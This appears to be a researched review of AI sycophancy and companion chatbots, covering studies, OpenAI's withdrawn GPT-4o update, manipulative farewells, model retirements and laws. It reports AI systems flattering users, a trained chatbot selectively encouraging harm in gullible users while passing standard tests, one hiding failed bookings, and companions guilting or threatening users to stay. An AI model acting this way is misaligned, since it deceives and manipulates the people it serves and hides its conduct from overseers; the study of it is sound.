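The researchers first tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The test used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes and 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Reddit users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

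The 49% is probably a difference in percentage points. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* attributes it to the advice requests and the Reddit posts, where the differences were 48% and 51%. The Reddit users' rate was zero, and a relative increase can't be calculated from zero. If the differences are in percentage points, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the advice requests, compared with 39% for people.

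These rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected what the user had done. The typical model seems to have taken a clear position on about 1,400 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it endorsed roughly one in ten of them overall, which is still too many but far less than half.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Each compared a sycophantic reply, which endorsed what the participant had done, with one that disapproved of it:

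| Participants | What they did | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 804 | Read a warm or neutral reply about an imagined conflict | +62% | −28% |
| 801 | Read a reply labelled as coming from an AI or a person | +43% | −21% |
| 800 | Discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot | +25% | −10% |

The percentages are changes in average ratings on a seven-point scale. The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and 50% of those in the sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

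People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A reward model trained on any of these three measures would have learned to favour sycophancy.

A warmer tone did not change how much the replies swayed people's judgement. Participants trusted replies labelled as AI-written less, but were influenced by them just as much. Stanford University reports that participants considered the sycophantic and disapproving chatbots equally objective, which may be because the flattery was often subtle. For example, one man had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and a model told him, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand their relationship.

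If these effects last, they could matter most to people with few relationships, who have fewer friends left if they lose one by refusing to apologise. But the researchers measured what people intended to do straight after a conversation, not whether anyone made up with a friend. They also didn't include a group that received no advice, so much of the difference could have arisen because the disapproving replies made people humbler.

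### Do people want ever more of it?

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which included a comparison group that received no AI advice, found less cause for alarm. Its 1,500 participants made choices such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and then some of them discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up closer together if they had used the chatbot than if they hadn't, apparently because even slanted advice contained useful information.

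Participants found a deliberately more sycophantic version of the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less keen to use it again.

Conlon and Schwardmann's findings are compatible with Cheng and colleagues' results. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fairly agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. People seem to like some validation but dislike an excess of it. Similarly, participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial grew most attached to a moderately friendly model. Choosing an investment is also less personal than deciding who was to blame for an argument, so people may have minded disagreement less.

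User preferences therefore give companies a reason to supply validation, but not an unlimited amount. Ratings from a single conversation could still lead a company to supply too much, because people's enjoyment of a friendly model tends to fade.

### Flattering only the people who reward it

A chatbot that can tell which users like gushing praise can learn to give it to them, even though most users dislike it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how this could happen. They took a small Meta model that had already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by another language model.

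In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When all of the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users reward encouragement and gave them backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else sensible advice. The researchers report that it could do this even when the backgrounds didn't describe anyone as gullible.

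A simple calculation shows why training would produce this. Suppose 98% of users give candour an average reward of 0.6 and flattery 0.5, while the other 2% give candour 0.3 and flattery 0.9. (These numbers are invented.)

| What the chatbot does | Reward from the 98% | Reward from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is candid with everyone | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.594 |
| Flatters everyone | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.508 |
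| Flatters only the 2% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.606 |

A chatbot that has to treat everyone alike earns the most reward by being candid. If it can recognise the 2%, it can raise its average reward by 0.012 by flattering only them. The company would see slightly higher satisfaction, and someone testing the chatbot as an ordinary user would find it as candid as before.

A chatbot that treated all users alike would start flattering everyone if the users who reward flattery supplied more than a seventh of the feedback. If they were only 2% of users but each sent 12 times as many messages as other users, and every message counted equally, they would supply about a fifth.

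Training for approval could lead a model to treat lonely people differently without anyone at the company intending it. The model might learn that users who write at 3am or mention having no friends tend to reward agreement, and agree with them more. That depends on lonely people rewarding flattery more than others do, and some may not. Swann's research suggests that people with a low opinion of themselves can find praise hard to believe.

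Williams and colleagues' results don't show that any commercial chatbot does this, because their users were simulated, the clues were in the users' backgrounds, and the largest model they tested had only 27 billion parameters. But they do suggest that such behavior would be hard to detect. When 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training.

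The problem was also difficult to fix. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but one travel-booking chatbot that had learned to hide failed bookings from its users stopped lying and tried to talk them out of their trips instead.

Companies already give chatbots information that could help them tell users apart, such as memories of earlier conversations. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with messages that called for some disagreement. Placing a profile of the user just before the message raised the share of replies that wrongly agreed by seven percentage points. Including earlier conversation from a different person also increased agreement, so models may become more agreeable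 in personal conversations, whoever the user is.

### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that was so sycophantic the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said that, as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In its first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

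OpenAI had made several changes at once, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their responses with those of people using the old one. The new model did well. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy. It released the model because users seemed to like it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

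OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a release.

Later reporting suggests that return visits also influenced the decision. For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said that users had preferred the replies of one candidate version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that it was too prone to prolong conversations and validate people.

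OpenAI's account is less specific. The company lists "usage patterns" among what it measures in such tests, but doesn't mention daily visits when explaining its choice. OpenAI treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but people also return to chatbots that flatter them.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the earlier version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, and Sam Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than older versions. GPT-5, which was less validating, replaced it as the default in August. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were still using it every day.

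### Is user approval the main cause?

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most of a model's sycophancy can appear before the model learns from people's preferences. The usual explanation of sycophancy, which fits the GPT-4o episode, attributes it to those preferences. The researchers examined three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training, and gave every copy three sycophancy tests.

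Before preference training, models trained on example replies were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the test closest to companionship, which covers personal advice and moral disputes, sycophancy scores rose from 41–53% in the original models to 75–84% after training on example replies.

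These models are a poor guide to what happens when a company trains on clicks or return visits, because their preference training used prepared sets of preferred and rejected replies. If a developer also uses example replies written by a chatbot that learned to please its users, the new model may learn to do the same, even if it isn't trained on any ratings.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three public collections of human choices between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in two collections and 52% in the third. The preference was often strongest when the user was right, in which case agreeing is not sycophantic.

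The preference for agreeable replies also depended on who was choosing. In Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers to their own questions, the more agreeable reply won 23 percentage points more often than it lost, even when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Among paid annotators in five countries, it lost slightly more often than it won. People may value candour more when they aren't the ones receiving it, so a company that trains its chatbot on its own users' choices could end up with a more flattering one than a company that pays other people to judge.

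A 59% preference is weak, but it is close to the 60% that became 88% in the earlier calculation. Real training is more complicated because reward models also respond to accuracy, length and many other features, any of which might outweigh agreement.

Developers can also produce sycophancy without feedback from users. Many now have an AI model score replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained one small model with criteria that stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness, and another with criteria that played those values down. The first wrongly agreed with users about three percentage points more often. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values had mixed results.

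### How sycophantic are chatbots in 2026?

The newest chatbots still give way to users too often, particularly in long or personal conversations, but the problem doesn't seem to be getting worse. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time, although assistants have become friendlier.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A simulated user sent each model five messages, repeating a request, pleading or pushing back, and the researchers scored sycophancy separately from how well the model acknowledged the user's feelings. The models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Telling them to put facts first made them less sycophantic, but also more dismissive of what users had shared.

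Someone who wants comfort needs a chatbot to be both sympathetic and accurate. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a man whose friends have humiliated him for believing the earth is flat. A good reply would sympathise about the humiliation and still tell him the earth is round.

Models fail less often in ordinary use than on the test, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where they could, kept one that another model had failed.

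Figures from real conversations are lower. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships, where a lonely person might be most likely to want advice, and 38% for those about spirituality. Anthropic found these rates even though it was assessing its own product with its own automated classifier.

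No single figure can describe how sycophantic a model is, because tests measure different things. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of whether chatbots abandon correct answers under pressure, but the least sycophantic on a test of personal advice. The study also found that the same model can behave differently in a consumer app than through the interface that software developers use. Researchers often test models through the developer interface, but people who talk to ChatGPT about their day are almost certainly using the app.

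## How do products hold attached users, and what happens when they change?

When users say goodbye, some companion apps make them feel guilty, plead with them to stay or hint at something they will miss, and experiments show that such replies keep people talking a little longer. Apps also message users first, remember personal details and charge for closer relationships, but there is less evidence that these features keep people using them. Changing a product can also hurt people who are attached to it. After Replika removed a feature and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, some users wrote about the change as if someone had died, and both companies partly reversed their decisions.

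### Saying goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, which gives the app a chance to persuade them to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot and in about 12% of those in two newer datasets. Longer conversations were more likely to include one.

The researchers tested how PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish respond to goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user, although the abstract refers to "real farewells". In each conversation, GPT-4o and the companion exchanged four pairs of messages before the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app and looked for six kinds of emotional manipulation.

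Five of the apps used these tactics, in 374 of their 1,000 replies to goodbyes (37.4%). The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used them. Most conversations don't include a goodbye. If people said goodbye to these five apps as often as they did in the other datasets, they would get such a reply in roughly 4–9% of conversations.

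To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes to a version of Jessie, the chatbot from the loneliness experiments. Participants were then told to choose a farewell message, and Jessie replied either neutrally or with one of five tactics. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Tactic | Example from the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average extra time |
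|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds |
| Saying it is too soon to go | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Claiming to need the user | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Demanding an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Hinting at something to come | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Acting out physical restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds |
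| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

The paper's best-known figure, that manipulation increased engagement "by up to 14×", refers to the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye. The average rose from 0.23 to 3.6 when Jessie hinted at having something more to say. The most effective tactic added 82 seconds to the conversation. The participants also hadn't decided to leave for reasons of their own, so they may have been easier to delay than people who needed to be somewhere else.

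Participants didn't seem to stay for pleasure. De Freitas and colleagues asked how curious, angry and guilty people had felt just after Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity helped explain why the hint worked. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages in response to every tactic, but not why they stayed longer. Guilt and expected enjoyment explained neither. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply, and three quarters of the participants had repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, but one wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

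In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on much of a relationship. Guilt might depend on one, because people who had known Jessie for fifteen minutes had little reason to feel guilty about leaving. Someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year may react differently.

The researchers then showed 1,137 other people a short exchange ending in one of these replies and asked whether they would stop using such an app. On a 100-point scale, intention to quit was 74 after the physical restraint, 70 after the claim to need the user and 43 after the hint, which was about the same as the 46 after a neutral reply. The tactic that kept people longest was therefore also the least likely to make people want to quit, and a company that tracked only complaints and cancellations might see no reason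 to remove it.

### Companions that ask for care

A chatbot can also keep someone using it by seeming to need them. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot as young adults, 13 of whom shared parts of their chats. Six participants had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the rest companion apps.

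One woman said her companion kept asking whether she really loved it and rejected her answer when she swore that she did. A man looking for comfort told his companion that he was tired of studying. It asked whether he would "stop talking to me altogether" once his life improved, and he immediately began comforting it, asking what was wrong.

These demands may be part of the chatbot's appeal, though they don't fit the picture of a companion that gives approval and asks for nothing. If Li is right that people need to give support as well as receive it, a chatbot that asks for reassurance offers an imitation of that exchange. This could appeal most to people who feel they matter to nobody.

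Some companions presented themselves as more understanding than the user's family. When one woman's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion said they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to stay by her side even if others didn't understand her. Another woman told her companion she wanted to go out and talk to people. It agreed that she should, then added, "But until then, you always have me."

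One woman tried to leave a possessive companion on Character.AI, and it replied that it would kill itself if she did. She told the researchers that she was now afraid to try another relationship with a chatbot.

The study had only 16 participants, and Chen and Hiniker approached some of them because they had posted about their relationships online, so it can't show how common any of this is. It also can't show that neediness keeps people using an app. Six of the 16 relationships had ended, and some participants found possessive or demanding behaviour off-putting, as did the people who read Jessie's replies.

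### Messages, memory and paid closeness

Apps can also try to bring people back after they leave. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants was visiting her boyfriend when her companion sent notifications asking where she was and saying, "I could be better." Another suspected that such messages were partly the company's way of getting her to chat, but still read them as a sign that her companion needed company. Neither account shows how many extra visits the messages produced. A company could easily measure this by turning the messages off for a random half of its users.

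A chatbot's memory may keep people using it in two ways. It can make the chatbot seem to care, as it did for a participant whose chatbot brought up a small detail she had mentioned days before. It also makes leaving harder, because a rival's chatbot would have no record of past conversations. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory made little difference to attachment, but a month of short sessions is weak evidence about someone who has shared jokes with a chatbot for two years.

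Some companies charge for closeness directly. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Replika offered basic conversation for free. Subscribers paid $19.99 a month, or $299.99 for lifetime access, for benefits that included choosing a relationship such as partner, spouse or sibling. About half of users were in a romantic relationship with their Replika. xAI's Ani launched with an affection score that rose as people talked to her, and higher scores unlocked more sexual content.

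Lifetime subscribers felt closer to their Replika than people who paid by the month or year. That doesn't show that buying a lifetime subscription made them feel closer, since people who already loved their Replika had more reason to buy one.

One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said her AI boyfriend would block her when they argued, and winning him back used up her daily allowance of free messages, "and then you have to pay for more". The company set the allowance, but we can't tell from her account whether it intended the arguments to sell messages.

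### Did anyone design this?

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are "designed to hold on tightly to their users", but they inferred the design from what the chatbots did. Companies plainly chose some features, including notifications, message limits and paid relationships. It is much harder to tell why a chatbot pleads with users to stay. A developer may have instructed the model to discourage people from leaving, or trained it to prolong conversations. The model may also have learned to plead from fiction, in which lovers often beg each other to stay.

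Users also write many of the characters. The companion that threatened suicide was another user's creation, based on a mentally ill character in a book. In their farewell tests on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, De Freitas and colleagues picked popular characters at random. If users like possessive boyfriend characters, some of the manipulation in those apps may reflect what users wrote and chose.

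Clingy replies may not come from training for longer conversations. Chai's researchers had experimented with such training, yet Chai gave clingy replies less often than the other four apps that gave them. This evidence is weak, because the experiments took place two years before the study by De Freitas and colleagues, who tested Chai through a developer interface that may not behave like the app. Their study does not establish whether the replies came from instructions, training or something else.

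People respond to a pleading message the same way whatever its cause, but the cause affects how a company can remove it. A company can delete an instruction in minutes, but a habit learned in training may be much harder to remove, as Williams and colleagues found when they tried to train manipulation out of their chatbots. Flourish's results suggest that companies can avoid the problem. Even if nobody wrote the messages, a company that measures its chatbot's farewells and leaves them unchanged has chosen to keep them.

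### Replika in 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. Replika tightened age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play for everyone. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now replied, "let's change the subject".

De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February of that year. After the change, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and from about 25% to 38% of all posts. Posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321. Posts containing phrases that suggest poor mental health, such as "I want to die", rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts. The forums' moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

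Some users grieved when their Replika changed, and weren't just angry about losing something they had paid for. The researchers read 100 of the Reddit posts that their software had classed as sad. Sixty linked explicit sadness to changes in a Replika, and 40 described losing their Replika completely. People who were upset had more reason to post, so the posts can't be used to estimate how many of Replika's users felt this way.

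In a separate survey, 120 Replika users imagined losing various things they used or loved. They expected losing their Replika to disappoint them about as much as losing a favourite app or car. But they expected to mourn their Replika more than anything else on the list except a pet (64 points out of 100 for Replika, 75 for a pet).

The researchers think people grieve because the companion no longer seems to be the same individual, which could happen even if an update improved it. In one experiment, 302 users of companion apps imagined different updates. Those who imagined their companion getting better at understanding language expected to mourn slightly more than those who imagined it staying the same (21 points against 14). Expected mourning rose to 40 points among those who imagined that their companion could now talk to over 8,000 other users and was in love with more than 600 of them.

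On 24 March, seven weeks after the change, Replika let people who had joined before February go back to their old companions. Another experiment, with 320 companion users, suggests that this probably helped. Those who imagined their companion turning cold expected to mourn less if they could restore the old version (39 points instead of 51), but still far more than those who imagined no change and no such option (8 points). These are all predictions, and people may misjudge how they would feel.

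### Two farewells to GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy and removed it from ChatGPT. It restored GPT-4o within days, then retired it for good on 13 February 2026. GPT-4o was the model with the overly flattering update, and many people liked its manner. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that it had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when GPT-5 launched.

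People protested online under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts from the protest's first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One student had told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Others objected to having no say. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

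Lai argues that this loss of choice turned private complaints into a protest about users' rights. Many of the posts fit that explanation, but the evidence is that phrases about lost choice and phrases about rights appear in the same posts, and people who complain about one would probably mention the other anyway. The posts also came from only 381 accounts.

Wu followed the protest for longer, collecting 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts up to March 2026, and classified them with GPT-4o mini. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, with each post able to count towards two reasons, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with it, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement.

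These figures complicate the claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) that the protest was grief caused by attachment and "not a rational assessment of capability loss". Someone can grieve for GPT-4o and still be right that GPT-5 was worse at helping them write a novel. OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o partly because paying customers needed time to move creative work to another model, and partly because they preferred its warmth.

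Posts suggest that reactions varied a good deal between groups of users. De Freitas reports that Replika users showed more sadness and loss on Reddit in 2023 than ChatGPT users did after the switch to GPT-5, perhaps because fewer ChatGPT users saw the chatbot as a companion. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) reports that 78% of Japanese posts about losing GPT-4o used the language of attachment, compared with 38% of English ones. Culture may not explain this gap, because people who post in each language may differ in many other ways.

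OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before the final retirement of GPT-4o, which 0.1% of users were still choosing each day. Fortune estimates that this came to about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its roughly 800 million weekly users in late 2025, the total would be closer to 800,000. Only paying customers could still select the model, so the percentage understates its popularity among people who had a choice.

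People protested a second time despite the notice. Wu found more posts around the February retirement than at any other time, although a committed group wrote many of them, with accounts averaging about ten posts each over the eight months.

### Character.AI's teenagers and its users' chats

In October 2025, facing lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers, Character.AI announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. It first limited their chats to two hours a day, and the ban took full effect in late November. Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, quotes the company calling these "extraordinary steps".

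The ban protected teenagers from further harm on Character.AI, but it also took characters away from teenagers who had been using them happily. Some presumably lied about their age or moved to apps with fewer safeguards. Research on adults who lost a Replika or GPT-4o is a poor guide to how the rest coped.

Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 raised a different problem, because a companion's memory of someone is also a record of what that person said in private. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs, a company incorporated one day earlier, to open the bidding for its app and user data at $10 million. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it disclose that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

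The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. They said the data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. They also accused the company of breaking a promise to its users, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. An early version of the sale contract left out all nine conditions the states wanted, Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The later agreement with Smirks and Pangs would move people's chats without asking them again, and its privacy promises would end when the sale closed, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

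Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That is about $1.18 for each American account, and the price also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models. Disney won a separate $20 million deal for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and certain legal claims.

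In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling data "to a data buyer". It said chats would move with the platform so that people could keep their characters and histories, and that no accounts or data of under-18s would transfer. The company can only exclude users it knows to be under 18, so the account of a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 could still be transferred.

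As of 5 December 2026, the sale still needed court approval. The judge was due to hear the case on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete both deals around the end of the month.

Users' interests conflict here as well. Deleting every chat would protect people who confided in a character and have since forgotten about it, but it would erase companions that other people talk to every day. Asking each user before moving their chats would serve both groups better. It would probably also leave the buyer with fewer chats, because many former users would never reply.

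### Change the product or leave it alone?

When a company learns that its chatbot is harming some people, replacing it with a safer version may distress users who are attached to the old one. Keeping the old version leaves those users at risk and lets more people become attached, which makes the eventual change more painful.

Suppose the existing chatbot seriously harms one attached user in 1,000 each month, and an abrupt change would seriously harm one in 200, but only once. After five months, leaving the chatbot alone would have done as much damage as changing it. Now suppose that giving notice halves the harm from the change, while the old risk continues until the change takes effect:

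| Policy | Harm from waiting, per 1,000 users | Harm from the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change at once | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Two months' notice | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Six months' notice | 6 | 2.5 | 8.5 |

These numbers are invented, and Reddit posts can't supply real ones. *The GPT-4o Shock* advises withdrawing models gradually, with a short period in which people can use both old and new versions. The numbers illustrate why this advice makes sense only if the period is short. A company could keep a merely irritating chatbot available for a year, but it should immediately withdraw one that encourages suicidal users.

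Changing a chatbot also puts the company's revenue at risk. Replika's users asked for refunds, and OpenAI heard from its paying customers within hours. The users who suffer most are often the most valuable customers. People protected by the safer version may never know it, so they have no reason to thank the company or keep subscribing. Commercial pressure therefore favours restoring the old version, whether or not it is safe. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who considers this a safety problem in itself, because a chatbot tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal.

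Replika compromised by restoring the old companions only for existing users. That spared them further grief and kept newcomers from getting attached to a feature the company no longer wanted to offer. But existing users were already attached, so if the feature was harmful, the compromise left it available to the people most at risk.

OpenAI tried changing only the riskiest conversations. In September 2025, Wu reports, it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Users could keep GPT-4o for everything else, but a different model could take over partway through a conversation with someone in distress. Users protested again. With GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI instead tried to make the replacement more appealing by improving its personality and letting users choose its tone. Fortune reports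 that the company also added guardrails to discourage the kind of relationship people had formed with GPT-4o. Some of GPT-4o's remaining users complained that the new models didn't connect with them in the same way, which OpenAI may have partly intended.

A company that runs out of money may have to close its chatbot with no replacement. Lai describes research by Jaime Banks on the shutdown of Soulmate, a companion app whose users spoke of deletion, departure or death. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service. Letting people export their chats and their companion's description would make it easier to do this, and to leave an app that treats them badly. But the new service might have fewer safeguards, and users would arrive already attached.

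## Can design rules or laws reduce the risk?

Companies can probably make chatbots less likely to foster attachment, but there is almost no evidence that design rules or laws make isolated people less lonely. American legislators have concentrated on children and on people who mention suicide. For isolated adults who aren't in crisis, they usually require at most a notice that the chatbot isn't human.

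### Reminders that it isn't human

New York's companion law has been in force since November 2025. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (New York State Legislature, 2025) requires companies to tell users at the start of a conversation that they aren't talking to a human, though not more than once a day, and to repeat the notice every three hours if the conversation continues. Character.AI's users averaged about two hours a day, so someone could easily talk to a companion for 14 hours a week and never see the repeated notice.

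More frequent reminders that a companion is software might not help, because most users already know. Cheng and colleagues found that labelling advice as AI-written didn't reduce its influence, and Yin and colleagues found that such a label made people feel less heard. A reminder might therefore take away some of a lonely person's comfort without making them less dependent.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that compulsory reminders that a chatbot isn't human could hurt isolated users by drawing attention to the human company they lack. They also pointed out that some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, so a reminder could encourage them to confide in it. They based this on related research, not on a trial of the reminders themselves.

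Others think the notices are too weak. In *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, Pincus told Washington State's legislators that a notice every three hours couldn't counteract a chatbot that constantly calls itself "I", though this was his opinion rather than a research finding.

Shi and colleagues propose telling new users that talking to AI may gradually make them less inclined to confide in humans, and notifying them when a practical conversation turns emotional. The second notice could reach someone who asks ChatGPT to draft an apology and ends up talking about their marriage. But Shi and colleagues report no tests of either notice, and a message that appears just as someone starts to confide could feel like a rebuff.

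### Breaks, time limits and age limits

OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, but its announcement gave no figures on whether people took breaks. Research on gambling suggests that few people would take them. Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths studied a message that an online casino showed people after 1,000 consecutive slot machine games. A plain message ended 0.67% of the sessions in which it appeared, while a longer one with advice and a comparison with other players ended 1.39%.

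People can't easily dismiss a compulsory limit, but they may get round it. In 2019 China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues analysed over 7 billion hours of playing time and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common afterwards. Their data covered players of all ages, so the researchers could have missed a fall in heavy gaming among children.

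Limits that people set for themselves have better evidence behind them. In a study published in 2022, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave American smartphone users an app that let them restrict their own future use of social media and other tempting apps. The app reduced that use by about 16%, and the effect lasted throughout the three-month experiment. The study predates ChatGPT, but a companion app could offer the same option.

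It is less clear whether spending less time with a chatbot would make isolated people less lonely. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely, but most had used AI mainly for productivity. Someone whose companion switches off after an hour might phone a friend or spend the rest of the evening alone.

Age limits, such as Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, do nothing for isolated adults.

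### Making chatbots less eager for a relationship

Kirk and colleagues' trial provides the best evidence for changing how chatbots behave. People became less attached to the less friendly models, although they grew to like them more over the month, and their emotional and social health was about the same with either kind. A company could therefore make its chatbot somewhat less friendly without obviously harming most users, but this would reduce their attachment to it, not their loneliness.

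In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec, its published rules for its models, instructing them to support people's ties to others, even if a user sees ChatGPT as a companion, and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its models in January 2026, Claude may give emotional support but should show that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

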